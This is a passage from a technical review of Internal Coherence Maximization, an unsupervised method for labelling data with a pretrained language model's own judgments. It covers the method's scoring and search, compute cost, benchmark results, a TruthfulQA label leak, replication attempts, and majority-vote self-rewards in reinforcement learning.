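inconsistency(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

The paper describes c as a function that checks whether two labels are consistent, which suggests a value of 1 for a consistent pair. But the score subtracts this sum, so c has to be 1 when two labels contradict each other and 0 when they don't. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, read it the same way and describe the term as a penalty for contradictory labels. The double sum visits every pair twice, so one contradiction adds 2 to the count. The full score is:

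U(D) = α · predictability(D) − inconsistency(D)

The constant α sets the weight of predictability, and Wen and colleagues start with α = 50.

People write the simple rules behind c. Two solutions to a GSM8K problem can't both be "True" if their final answers differ, and "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be "True". Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, add that solutions with the same final answer must share a label. Some data don't fit such rules. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to infer how people in different countries answer survey questions. They kept only questions with two or three possible answers, because on a five-point scale it is unclear which answers should count as equivalent.

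Sources differ on the rule used for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a short summary of their paper, Wen, Ankner and colleagues say that two different answers to one question can't both be correct. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule in use grouped answers by their golden labels, which come from the answer key. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, and the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same golden label. The rule requires all four to get the same label, so a model that is sure about Rome gets the other three right as well. Because this gives the search some information from the answer key, a re-implementation should use the rule from the summary instead.

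### Why a penalty is not enough

An example adapted from Wen and colleagues shows how the two parts of the score interact. There are two queries with two responses each, and response B is the more harmless one both times. Each query gives two claims, "A is more harmless than B" and then "B is more harmless than A", so the correct labels for the four claims are False, True, False, True. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, and α is 50.

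| Labels | Probability of each label | α · predictability | Violations counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True (correct) | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |
| True, False, True, False (reversed) | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| True, False, False, True (mixed) | 0.50 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |

The correct labels score 50 × 4 × log 0.9 = −21.1. The all-"True" labelling contains two contradictory pairs, which the double sum counts as four violations, but it still scores almost seven points higher. Raising the probability of a single label from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 2.7 points, while a contradictory pair subtracts only 2. Lowering α to 20 narrows the gap, but the all-"True" labelling still scores slightly higher. In practice, Wen and colleagues report that many contradictions remained when they relied on the score alone, so ICM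 also repairs contradictions directly during the search.

The reversed labels are free of contradictions and follow just as simple a pattern as the correct ones. A model could learn from them that "True" marks the more harmful response. But that pattern conflicts with how people use "harmless" and "true" in the pretraining text, so the model gives the reversed labels a lower probability. ICM therefore relies on the meaning of the concept that the model learned in pretraining. CCS doesn't favor either labelling, because a probe and its reverse have the same loss. ICM would also have little basis for choosing between the two if the claims used an invented word in place of "harmless". In the comments on the forum post by Wen and colleagues, a reader who was replicating the method attributed much of its success to words in the prompts such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness".

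The mixed labels are right for one query and wrong for the other. Neither pair contradicts itself, so checking each pair separately would not reveal the error. ICM gives the mixed labels the lowest score of the four because the labels for one query do not help predict the labels for the other.

### The search

Each additional claim doubles the number of possible labellings, so the 2,560 training claims in the GSM8K experiment have far too many to score them all. Wen and colleagues therefore adapted simulated annealing, a search technique that accepts some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck, but accepts fewer of them as the search continues.

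ICM first gives random labels to eight claims and repairs any contradictions among them. Starting with no labels would give the model too little context to understand the task, while eight examples give it enough without adding much noise. When Wen and colleagues labelled everything at the start, either randomly or with the model's own zero-shot guesses, the search often got stuck with a poor set of labels.

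In each iteration, ICM then picks a claim to label. The claim may already have a label, which lets the search correct earlier mistakes. ICM gives unlabelled claims that are logically related to a labelled one a higher weight, for example 100 times the normal weight, because it can apply the consistency rules only once related claims have labels. It then puts the other labelled claims into the prompt and gives the chosen claim the label to which the model assigns the higher probability.

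The new label may contradict an old one. Suppose the set already contains the four-pencil solution marked "True", and the model now labels the five-pencil solution "True". The labels are consistent if only "five" is true, only "four" is true, or neither is. ICM scores each of these options and keeps the best. If several pairs conflict, it repeats the repair up to a fixed number of times. It compares the old and new scores only after these repairs, because otherwise a correct label that contradicted several wrong ones would lower the score, and the search might reject it and keep the old mistakes.

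The paper's text and pseudocode differ on how ICM repairs contradictory labels. In the text, ICM replaces them with the best consistent combination. In the pseudocode, it does this only if the score rises, so the all-"True" labelling could remain. Changing one of its pairs to "False, True" would remove two counted violations and add 2 points. But if the change also lowered the probability of each label from 0.95 to 0.94, predictability would fall by 2.1 points, and ICM would keep the contradictory labels. An implementation that follows the text avoids this problem.

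Finally, ICM decides whether to keep the result. Let Δ be the new score minus the old one. If Δ is positive, ICM keeps the change. If not, it keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where T is the temperature. At iteration n the temperature is:

T = max(T_min, T₀ / (1 + β log n))

The settings are T₀ = 10, T_min = 0.01 and β = 0.99, so the temperature starts at 10 and is still about 1.1 after 2,560 iterations. In practice it never gets near 0.01, because it falls only with the logarithm of n.

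Both α and the temperature affect how likely ICM is to accept a new label. If a label has a probability of 0.9 and leaves the other predictions unchanged, adding it still lowers the score by 5.3 points, because every term in the sum is negative. ICM would have a 59% chance of accepting this label in the first iteration, but only a 1% chance after 2,560 iterations. With α = 20, the later figure would be 16%. Wen and colleagues likewise found that a large α usually gives better labels but can make the search reject too many of them. When the search was slow on the training data, they lowered α to 20 or 30, which requires no labelled validation data.

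Existing implementations may not compute exactly the published formula. Mahbub and colleagues list the same α and the same starting and final temperatures, but their tables contain coherence scores between 99 and 150. A sum of log probabilities minus a count of violations can't exceed zero, so they must have measured predictability on some other scale. Anyone working from the formula alone will probably need to retune α and the temperature. Mahbub and colleagues also repeat the search from several random starts and keep the highest-scoring labelling, a sensible precaution for such a random method.

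Prompt format also affects the results. Shrivastava and colleagues noticed that the prompts in the released code ended with a space. Llama's tokenizer normally attaches a space to the start of the next word, so after a trailing space the model is more likely to produce a number than "True" or "False". Removing the space improved the model's predictions. Using the released code and the original settings, they also failed to reproduce the published results on two datasets, where label accuracy rose at first and then fell before the search finished.

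### How much computation the search needs

ICM takes a lot of compute because each label needs its own prompt, which contains all the other labels. Scoring a set of labels therefore takes one forward pass (one run of the model on a prompt) per label. As Shrivastava and colleagues point out, the set grows from almost nothing to n labels during the search, so each claim takes at least n/2 passes on average. The total is at least n²/2, or about 33,000 passes for 256 claims and more than three million for 2,560. Later passes are also slower because the prompts get longer as the set grows.

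The true figure is higher, because the search often needs more than one iteration for each label it keeps. When Wen and colleagues labelled 128 claims from each dataset, they needed an average of 2.0 iterations per claim on Alpaca, 2.5 on TruthfulQA and 3.9 on GSM8K. An earlier version of their paper listed these figures as forward passes, which made ICM appear to need far less compute than it does. Repairs add more compute, since ICM must score each combination of labels it considers separately.

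Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 claims with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on four H200s, which are high-end data-centre GPUs. With bootstrapping, the computation required grows only in proportion to the number of claims, and they labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Mahbub and colleagues report that each search took four to six hours. Alizadeh and colleagues used 2,024 of about 1.7 million available moral judgments because ICM needs so much computation.

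### A version for larger datasets

Computation is not the only obstacle to using ICM at scale. All the labelled examples have to fit into one prompt, and a single example from the data used to train a commercial chatbot can run to thousands of tokens. Wen and colleagues therefore describe a version that replaces the long prompt with fine-tuning. Instead of reading the other labels in context, the model trains on them:

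1. The pretrained model labels every example zero-shot, and a repair step removes the contradictions.
2. The examples are split at random into several parts, or folds, with logically related examples in the same fold.
3. For each fold, a copy of the model trains on the labels in all the other folds and then relabels the examples in this one.
4. Within each group of related examples, the label with the highest probability stays, and the others change to agree with it.
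5. The model trains on the new labels from all the folds, and the process starts again from the split for a set number of rounds.

An exact equivalent of mutual predictability would need a separate model for every example, trained on all the others. Splitting the examples into folds approximates this with fewer models. With 5,000 examples in ten folds, each label comes from a model trained on 4,500 other examples instead of 4,999. This takes ten fine-tuning runs instead of 5,000, and they can run in parallel. Keeping related examples in the same fold also prevents a model from predicting the label of "A is better than B" because it trained on the label of "B is better than A".

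The repair in this version is cruder, because scoring every consistent combination would require fine-tuning a model for each. Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.95 for the five-pencil solution and 0.70 for the four-pencil solution. The first label stays because the model is more confident in it, and the second becomes "False". If the most confident label is wrong, the mistake spreads to the whole group. The pseudocode for this step picks the label that maximizes c, so c has to be 1 for consistent labels here, which is the opposite of its meaning in the score.

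The rule also doesn't cover groups whose most confident label is "False", since one solution being wrong doesn't show whether another is right. Shrivastava and colleagues use a similar fix that covers this case. They find the solution that the model rates most likely to be true. If the model rates it more likely true than false, they label that solution and all others with the same answer "True" and the rest "False". If not, they label every solution "False".

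The large-scale version does not use a temperature, reject labels or compute the full score. It also starts with zero-shot labels for the whole dataset, a starting point from which the original search often got stuck. In effect, it is bootstrapping with a consistency rule and fine-tuning instead of prompting. It should still tend to make the labels more predictable from one another, since each new label is the one to which a model trained on the others assigns the highest probability.

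### From labels to an assistant

Once the search ends, developers can use the labels as they would human labels. They can put the labels in a prompt as examples, fine-tune a classifier on them, or use them to train a reward model. Although ICM itself only judges claims, developers can use the reward model to train an assistant that writes its own answers.

A label of "True" on the claim that response A is better than response B is a preference for A. Reward models usually learn from such preferences by giving each response a score r, and the probability that A is the better response is then:

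P(A is better) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the scores so that the labelled preferences become probable.

Wen and colleagues applied ICM to data that Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.5 Haiku. They took nearly 400,000 pairs of responses, without the human preferences, and asked which response in each pair was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". ICM labelled 6,000 of the pairs using the older Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers trained a first reward model on those labels, used it to produce pseudo-labels for the remaining pairs, and trained the final reward model on the full set. Only about 1.5% of the final labels therefore came directly from ICM.

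In the last stage, Wen and colleagues used this reward model to train the pretrained Claude 3.5 Haiku with 20,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant in the same way, but with a reward model based on human labels. The assistant trained with the ICM-based reward model won 60% of the comparisons between the two. Wen and colleagues describe using different Claude models for the reward model and the assistant as an oversight.

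No person judged a response during this training, but people had chosen the queries and the wording of the question. The long chain of steps also gives errors more chances to spread. If the 6,000 labels consistently favoured, say, longer responses, the first reward model would learn that preference and apply it to the other 394,000 pairs. Reinforcement learning would then train the assistant to write longer responses.

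### What ICM adds to CCS

The CCS losses score each contrast pair separately, so even an arbitrary rule, such as the parity of the word count, can reach the lowest loss. In ICM, every label affects the predicted probability of the others. Labels based on word-count parity would score well only if the model could infer that rule from the examples in its prompt, which is unlikely. Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to this weakness of CCS. It rules out arbitrary labellings, but not labellings based on other concepts that the model can easily infer, such as the opinion of a character in the text.

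A CCS probe is also limited to a weighted sum of activations from a single layer, while ICM uses the whole network and its ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. On the three benchmarks where Wen and colleagues compared the two methods, ICM was 10 to 28 points more accurate than CCS, though the rule for TruthfulQA may have inflated the largest gap.

A hybrid of the two methods offers some evidence about the source of ICM's advantage. In the comments on the forum post by Wen and colleagues, a researcher describes choosing labels so that a probe trained on some of the examples can predict the labels of the rest. Each label still depends on the others, but a simple classifier replaces the model's in-context predictions. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the hybrid did about as well as CCS. They attribute this to both methods looking for labels that divide the activations into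 two widely separated groups, which the confidence loss also rewards. In-context predictions may therefore contribute more to ICM's lead than the dependence between labels does. The comparison is inconclusive, because both probes were often nearly as accurate as a supervised probe, which left little room for a difference between them.

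## How close do self-generated labels come to human ones?

On benchmarks with about 2,000 training examples, models trained on ICM's labels score within about one percentage point of models trained on golden labels, and slightly above models trained on ordinary human labels. In later work, simpler methods recovered most of the same gain but fell behind golden labels on larger datasets, and one attempt to rerun ICM failed. The evidence suggests only that developers can, with little effort, bring out a concept that a pretrained model already has when the dataset is small and clean.

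### Results on the benchmarks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on pretrained Llama 3.1 models, using the 8-billion-parameter version for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter version for TruthfulQA and Alpaca. ICM labelled 2,560 training claims each for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and 2,048 for Alpaca. They then fine-tuned the same pretrained model on those labels and measured its accuracy on separate test claims. For comparison, they repeated the process with reference labels and with labels from GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI chat model. They also trained CCS probes on three of the tasks.

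| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (golden) | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (golden) | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (one annotator) | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (golden) | 77.0% | not tested |

With no training and no examples in the prompt, the pretrained models scored about 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca. On GSM8K, golden labels therefore raised accuracy by about 30 points and ICM's labels by about 29. The chat versions of the models had extensive further training, but they also did much worse than ICM when they judged the claims without examples.

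Alpaca has no answer key, because people have to judge which response is more helpful and harmless. One annotator labeled each training comparison, whereas Wen and colleagues used the majority vote of four people for each test label. ICM's 2.5-point lead is therefore over single-annotator crowdsourced labels, which are easier to beat than careful human judgment. The lead is also small, at about 23 of the 933 test claims.

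Wen and colleagues got the GPT-4o labels by sampling ten verdicts on each claim and taking the majority. On Alpaca these labels were about as useful as the human ones, and Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used to train commercial models may limit how well those models judge helpfulness. A simpler explanation for part of ICM's lead is that GPT-4o judged the claims one at a time, while ICM could use the other labels as examples and correct contradictions.

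Wen and colleagues gave CCS an advantage in the comparison by reporting its best layer and the better of its two orientations for each benchmark, both of which require labels to choose. CCS still scored barely above chance on Alpaca.

All three benchmarks are public, so Llama's pretraining text may have included the answers. Wen and colleagues could not inspect that text, but they argue that this is less of a concern because the models were close to guessing before training and the true-or-false format differs from that of the original GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The first reason is weak, because a model could have memorized an answer and still failed to use it until examples in the prompt made the task clear. Their assistant experiment is better evidence because it used private data that were not in the model's pretraining text.

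### A task that people find hard

Unsupervised elicitation is meant for tasks where people are poor judges. To simulate this situation, Wen and colleagues took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. They chose this task because pretrained models are already better at it than people, and because the bloggers had reported their gender, so the researchers could check the answers.

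Five freelance annotators, all native speakers, labelled 48 training examples and 100 test examples. They were right on 53.8% of the training examples and 60% of the test examples. ICM reached 79.7%, almost the same as golden labels. Prompting with the annotators' labels did not get the model to perform as well as it could, which is the problem unsupervised methods are meant to solve.

The 20-point gap between ICM and people is too large to blame on the small human sample, but much of it may have nothing to do with ICM. Shrivastava and colleagues, who tested ICM's components separately in January 2026, measured the pretrained model's accuracy without examples at about 75%, compared with about 65% in Wen and colleagues' tests. With golden labels in the prompt, Shrivastava's team measured about 78%, compared with 80% for Wen's. Shrivastava's team doesn't know why the results differ, though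 prompt format may be part of the reason. By their figures, the pretrained model without examples was already 15 points more accurate than people, and golden labels added only about three more.

### What kind of mistakes does ICM make?

Wen and colleagues tested whether accuracy alone explains how well a model learns from ICM's labels. They made a second set of labels with the same accuracy but with random errors, and put each set into prompts as examples. ICM's labels led to substantially better test accuracy every time.

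The likely reason is that random errors make the examples contradict each other. If a prompt marks one correct solution "True" and a very similar one "False", the model has trouble inferring what the labels mean. ICM's errors are more likely to match how the model itself would judge correctness, so the pattern stays clear. Mahbub and colleagues, who share a co-author with the ICM paper, repeated the comparison on opinion and preference data, and ICM's labels did better in 23 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. The size of the advantage is less certain. Mahbub and colleagues report a lead of roughly eight points on a set of international opinion surveys, but the accuracies they list for the separate parts of that data give an average lead of less than five.

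Both experiments used labels as examples in a prompt, and the result may not hold for fine-tuning on thousands of labels. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large training set, but a model can learn systematic errors as if they were part of the task. The consistency that makes ICM's labels good examples in a prompt could therefore be a disadvantage in fine-tuning.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether bad initial labels could make the search fail. They ran ICM on TruthfulQA with the smaller Llama model, starting from golden labels, random labels or labels that were all wrong. Random labels gave about the same average accuracy as golden ones, with slightly more variation between runs. Starting with only wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately, because the search can return to early labels and correct them. The test covered one model and one dataset, and TruthfulQA has a flaw that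 may have made recovery easier.

Removing the consistency rules made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search almost always ended with the same label on every claim. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability is the main reason ICM works, and that the rules mostly prevent this kind of collapse.

### Poems about the sun

ICM can only find a concept that the model already connects with the task. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues imagined someone who always prefers poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only the right answer contained the word "sun". The prompt asked only which poem was better. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, ICM did no better than guessing.

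The failure is not surprising, because the task was designed to be impossible. Nothing in the prompt mentions the sun, and the model's idea of a good poem has little to do with it. Labels based on the sun would still have been easy to predict from one another, since a model could pick up such a simple rule from a few examples. The search didn't find them because it starts with random labels and then relies on the model's existing idea of quality. A person could have conveyed the preference with a few labels or a single sentence.

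The experiment also shows why a good ICM score is not enough to trust the labels. Labels based on ordinary poetic quality could have been coherent and free of contradictions, and only someone who knew about the preference for the sun could have told that they were wrong.

### Training an assistant

The benchmarks have short questions and clear answers, unlike most chatbot tasks. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Wen and colleagues therefore used ICM to train a general assistant from the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet. They labeled 5,000 comparisons between responses with the large-scale version of ICM, then trained one reward model on those labels and another on production-grade human labels. They used each reward model for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and instruction following.

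The two assistants did equally well on average. The unsupervised one scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code, probably because, as Wen and colleagues suggest, the human labels were better on tasks with clear right answers. It also improved faster during training, about 2.5 times as fast on the chat categories.

These scores came from another reward model, the one for Claude 4 Opus, which rated the assistants' responses to prompts from the RewardBench benchmark. The assistants are therefore at parity by that model's ratings. It could share some preferences with the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet, for instance about style, which would favour the assistant trained on Sonnet's own labels. Human ratings would have been a useful check, as would programs that tested the maths and code answers.

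RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Among the reward models based on Claude 4 Sonnet, the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average than the unsupervised one. The difference was clearest on the hard chat questions and the mathematics questions. Most of the reward models were close to chance on these, but the Sonnet model trained on the 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

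Oddly, a less accurate reward model produced an equally good assistant. Perhaps the training tasks seldom depended on the distinctions the first model got wrong, or perhaps the Opus reward model did not detect the resulting errors. The published results do not show why.

ICM looked better when human labels were scarce. Using 5,000 examples and no human labels, the unsupervised reward model beat one trained on 512 human labels by 15.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The comparison is realistic because developers can often collect many more examples than experts can label.

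In the June 2025 version, Wen and colleagues made the stronger claim that both the unsupervised reward model and the assistant trained with it outperformed their human-supervised counterparts. That experiment used the older Haiku models. The unsupervised reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, against 72.2% for the human-supervised one. The assistant had a win rate of 60%, but in that experiment too a reward model did the scoring, in this case the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

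The human-supervised assistant it beat was not strong. The publicly released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic trained for longer on much more data, won 92% of its comparisons with that assistant.

The later experiments suggest why the claim became weaker. With 5,000 examples, ICM slightly outperformed human labels for Claude 3.5 Haiku but not for Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM's average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 69% to 79% with the stronger model, but accuracy with human labels rose more. Wen and colleagues still expect unsupervised methods to outperform human labels once models are far better than people at the tasks. That may be right, but in this comparison ICM lost its advantage with the stronger model.

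### How much of this requires ICM?

Shrivastava and colleagues tried to find out which parts of ICM matter by testing much simpler methods on the same datasets. They measured how much of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with golden labels each method recovered:

gap recovered = (accuracy of the method − zero-shot accuracy) / (accuracy with golden labels − zero-shot accuracy)

On GSM8K, prompts with randomly labelled examples reached about 61% accuracy, roughly ten points above zero-shot, while prompts with golden labels reached about 68%. Random labels therefore recovered about 10 of the 17 points between zero-shot and golden labels, or 59% of the gap.

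Random labels contain no information about which claims are true, but the examples still show the model what kind of claim it will see and how to answer. Across the datasets, prompts with random labels recovered between 53% and 93% of the gap. The effect was strongest on Alpaca, where one example with a random label brought accuracy to within a point of prompts with golden labels. Much of the improvement there seems to come from clarifying the task, which almost any set of labels can do.

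The best of the simple methods combined bootstrapping with consistency. The model first labelled some examples without help. The researchers used its predictions as the examples in prompts with eight labels each, then used the predictions from those prompts as examples in prompts with 128. After each round, they removed any contradictions. This recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. When they used similar methods to fine-tune the model instead, random labels recovered 62% to 96% and consistent bootstrapping recovered 91% to 99%.

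On GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions with the contradictions removed worked almost as well as fine-tuning on golden labels. Choosing only the most confident predictions as examples helped on TruthfulQA in the first round, but made little difference after further rounds.

Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping and consistency are the most useful parts of ICM, whereas Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability. These views conflict less than they seem to, because bootstrapping chooses each new label in light of earlier ones, which often makes the labels more predictable from one another even though nothing measures this directly. The simple methods' results do cast doubt on the need for ICM's compute-heavy search, but the comparison is imperfect. The ICM figures come from the original paper, whose prompts had a formatting flaw that may have lowered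 them.

If random labels can recover most of the gap on these benchmarks, then closing it is not a demanding test of a method meant for questions whose answers people cannot judge. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple techniques to bring out superhuman knowledge. Canavan and colleagues also point out that standard datasets tend to be balanced, have no feature more prominent than the truth, and contain only questions the model can answer.

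### What changes with more data

GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labelled training examples as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on golden labels improved accuracy by about ten points. Most of the simple unsupervised methods did not improve, and some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

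The collapse came from alternating between labelling and training. The model labelled 512 examples, trained on them, and then labelled the next 512 with its updated parameters, so mistakes in one batch could affect the labels in the next. Generating all the labels before any training prevented the collapse, but the larger dataset was still no more useful than the smaller one for random labels or bootstrapping.

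Shrivastava and colleagues explain the difference by what the model learns in each run. A small training run mostly brings out abilities the model already has, and its own labels are good enough for that. A larger run with golden labels probably teaches it something new, which its own labels cannot do because they contain only what it already knows. This explanation also fits the results on RewardBench, where Claude 4 Sonnet's own labels were less useful than 5,000 human ones, especially on hard questions.

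ICM itself was not tested on the larger datasets. The original search would have been impractical because it would need at least 30,000²/2 = 450 million runs of the model. The large-scale version of ICM would need far fewer runs and might do better than bootstrapping.

One result from the June 2025 experiment does not fit the pattern. The unsupervised reward model trained on nearly 400,000 comparisons and still beat the human-supervised one. The quality of the reference labels may explain the difference. Answer keys for arithmetic are almost always right, so more of these labels keep helping, whereas people often disagree about which response is better. If so, self-generated labels will fall behind soonest on tasks that already have reliable labels and therefore need self-generated ones least.

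### The leak in TruthfulQA

The near-parity on TruthfulQA is less trustworthy than the GSM8K result because, according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule grouped answers by their golden labels.

Grouping answers lets one confident judgment settle the labels for a whole group, and it can also show directly which label is right. The four European cities cannot all be the biggest, so if their answers must share a label, it has to be "False". The model might give a lower probability to labeling all four "True" because those labels would contradict each other in the prompt.

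Besides affecting the headline figure of 90.9%, the leak may have inflated ICM's leads of nine points over GPT-4o's labels and 28 over CCS. The test with wrong starting labels and the experiment on model size used the same dataset. In the model-size experiment, ICM fell moderately short of golden labels with the smaller Llama model but roughly matched them with the larger one. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule to make their results comparable, so their figures for consistent bootstrapping on TruthfulQA have the same problem.

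It's unclear how much the TruthfulQA results benefit from a consistency rule that uses the answer key. Wen and colleagues found that removing the consistency rules made the results only moderately worse, so this leak probably doesn't account for most of the gain. A new run with a rule that doesn't use the answer key would settle the question.

Wen and colleagues had looked for leaks themselves because the results seemed too good to be true. They repeated the experiments on different datasets, and one co-author replicated the findings on the pretrained Claude 3.5 Haiku with separate code. They also ran ICM on a copy of the data with the labels removed, but that would not have removed this leak if the groups were still in the file. The January 2026 revision of the paper still describes the rule as one that prevents two different answers from both being true, and does not mention the problem.

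### Attempts to repeat the results

In the failed reruns by Shrivastava and colleagues, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, roughly chance, before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it rose to about 65% and then fell to about 60%.

Stopping the search at its best point would not be a fair solution, because finding that point requires correct labels. In a real application, developers would see only ICM's score and might accept the final labels without knowing that earlier ones were much better.

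The ICM researchers confirmed that the settings were the ones they had used, which rules out a difference in settings as the explanation for the failed reruns. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues that they had run into similar problems. The January 2026 revision does not discuss the failed reruns. Their cause remains unknown, but the code may not have repaired contradictions properly. Without the consistency rules, the search on Alpaca nearly always gives every claim the same label, which would be right about half the time.

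Other groups have had more success, though on different tasks. Alizadeh and colleagues ran ICM with four models on everyday moral judgments and got at least 81% of the labels right. Mahbub and colleagues ran it with the original settings on six models. With the largest Llama model, ICM's labels worked about as well as golden labels when used as examples in prompts. Accuracy was 71.7% with ICM's labels and 71.2% with golden ones on one dataset, 81.9% and 81.0% on a second, and 78.7% and 79.2% on a third. With the small model OLMo-3-7B, ICM's labels gave worse results than using no examples on three of four datasets. A model apparently has to be fairly capable before its own labels are worth using.

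*Unsupervised Model Improvement via Internal Coherence Maximization* (2025), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes an independent version of the ICM code. The author used ICM's labels to train Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to prefer solutions labelled "True" over ones labelled "False". Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 63.2% to 66.0%, or 14 more correct answers. The model's score on a test of general ability fell from 12.2 to 8.4.

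None of these three projects repeated the original comparisons on GSM8K, TruthfulQA or Alpaca, so they show that ICM can work but don't confirm the published figures. For a developer who wants to label a couple of thousand examples, consistent bootstrapping is the safer choice for now. It has come close to golden labels on the same benchmarks, and it takes minutes, while ICM takes hours.

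## What happens when agreement with itself becomes the reward?

When a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself, its accuracy usually rises at first, sometimes as fast as it would with golden labels. On large datasets, accuracy later collapses while the reward keeps rising. ICM fixes its labels before the final training run, but these rewards keep shifting because each update to the model also changes the votes that determine its next rewards.

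### Rewarding agreement or confidence

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, train with the majority-vote reward, which treats the most frequent answer as a pseudo-label. For a solution y:

r(y) = 1 if y ends in the most frequent answer, and 0 otherwise

If 18 of 30 solutions to the pencil problem end in "five", the average reward is 18/30 = 0.6. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts this average from each reward. The 18 solutions then get 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and become more likely, while the other 12 get 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 and become less likely. If all 30 agree, every difference is zero and the problem has no further effect on the model.

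In TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), the model trains on the test questions without their answers. Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

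In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same reward in a method they called Self-Rewarded Training. They mostly trained on one set of problems and tested on others, which better shows whether the model has learned something general.

Confidence methods score each solution by how sure the model was while writing it. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a quantity called self-certainty, which He and colleagues write as:

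r(y) = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ π(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

Here x is the problem, T is the number of tokens in the solution, and π gives the model's probabilities for the next token. U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The reward is therefore high when the model concentrates its predictions on a few tokens. Entropy minimization similarly rewards low entropy, because entropy is high when the probabilities are spread evenly. None of these rewards requires a final answer that a program can compare with others.

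In direct comparisons, rewarding agreement has worked somewhat better than rewarding confidence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, tested both on the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 64.3% with self-certainty and to 72.6% with majority votes. Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, report 70.0% and 73.0% for the same model, and 72.8% for training with golden labels. This near tie doesn't show that votes are as good as golden labels, because the majority-vote model trained on the test questions, while the golden-label model trained on separate problems.

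### Why the leading answer takes over

He and colleagues derive what a majority-vote reward does to a single problem. They start from a common objective in reinforcement learning, which is to maximize:

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty that grows as the model π moves away from a reference model π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible π has a known formula:

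π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since the reward is 1 for solutions with the majority answer and 0 for the rest, the formula multiplies the first group by e^(1/β) and leaves the second unchanged before dividing both by Z. If the majority answer had a total probability of p, a full update changes it to:

p* = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

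Put differently, the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), grow by a factor of e^(1/β).

Suppose a model gives the wrong answer "four" to the pencil problem with probability 0.40, the correct answer "five" with probability 0.35, and other answers the rest of the time. With β = 1 the factor is e, or about 2.72. The first full update raises "four" to 0.40 × 2.72 / (0.40 × 2.72 + 0.60) = 0.64. "Five" gets no boost, so it falls to 0.35/1.69 = 0.21. Each later update starts from the result of the one before:

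| Answer | Start | 1 update | 2 updates | 3 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Four" (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| "Five" (correct) | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| All others | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The same arithmetic, which is the simplest form of sharpening, would have raised "five" to 0.93 if it had started at 0.40, because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

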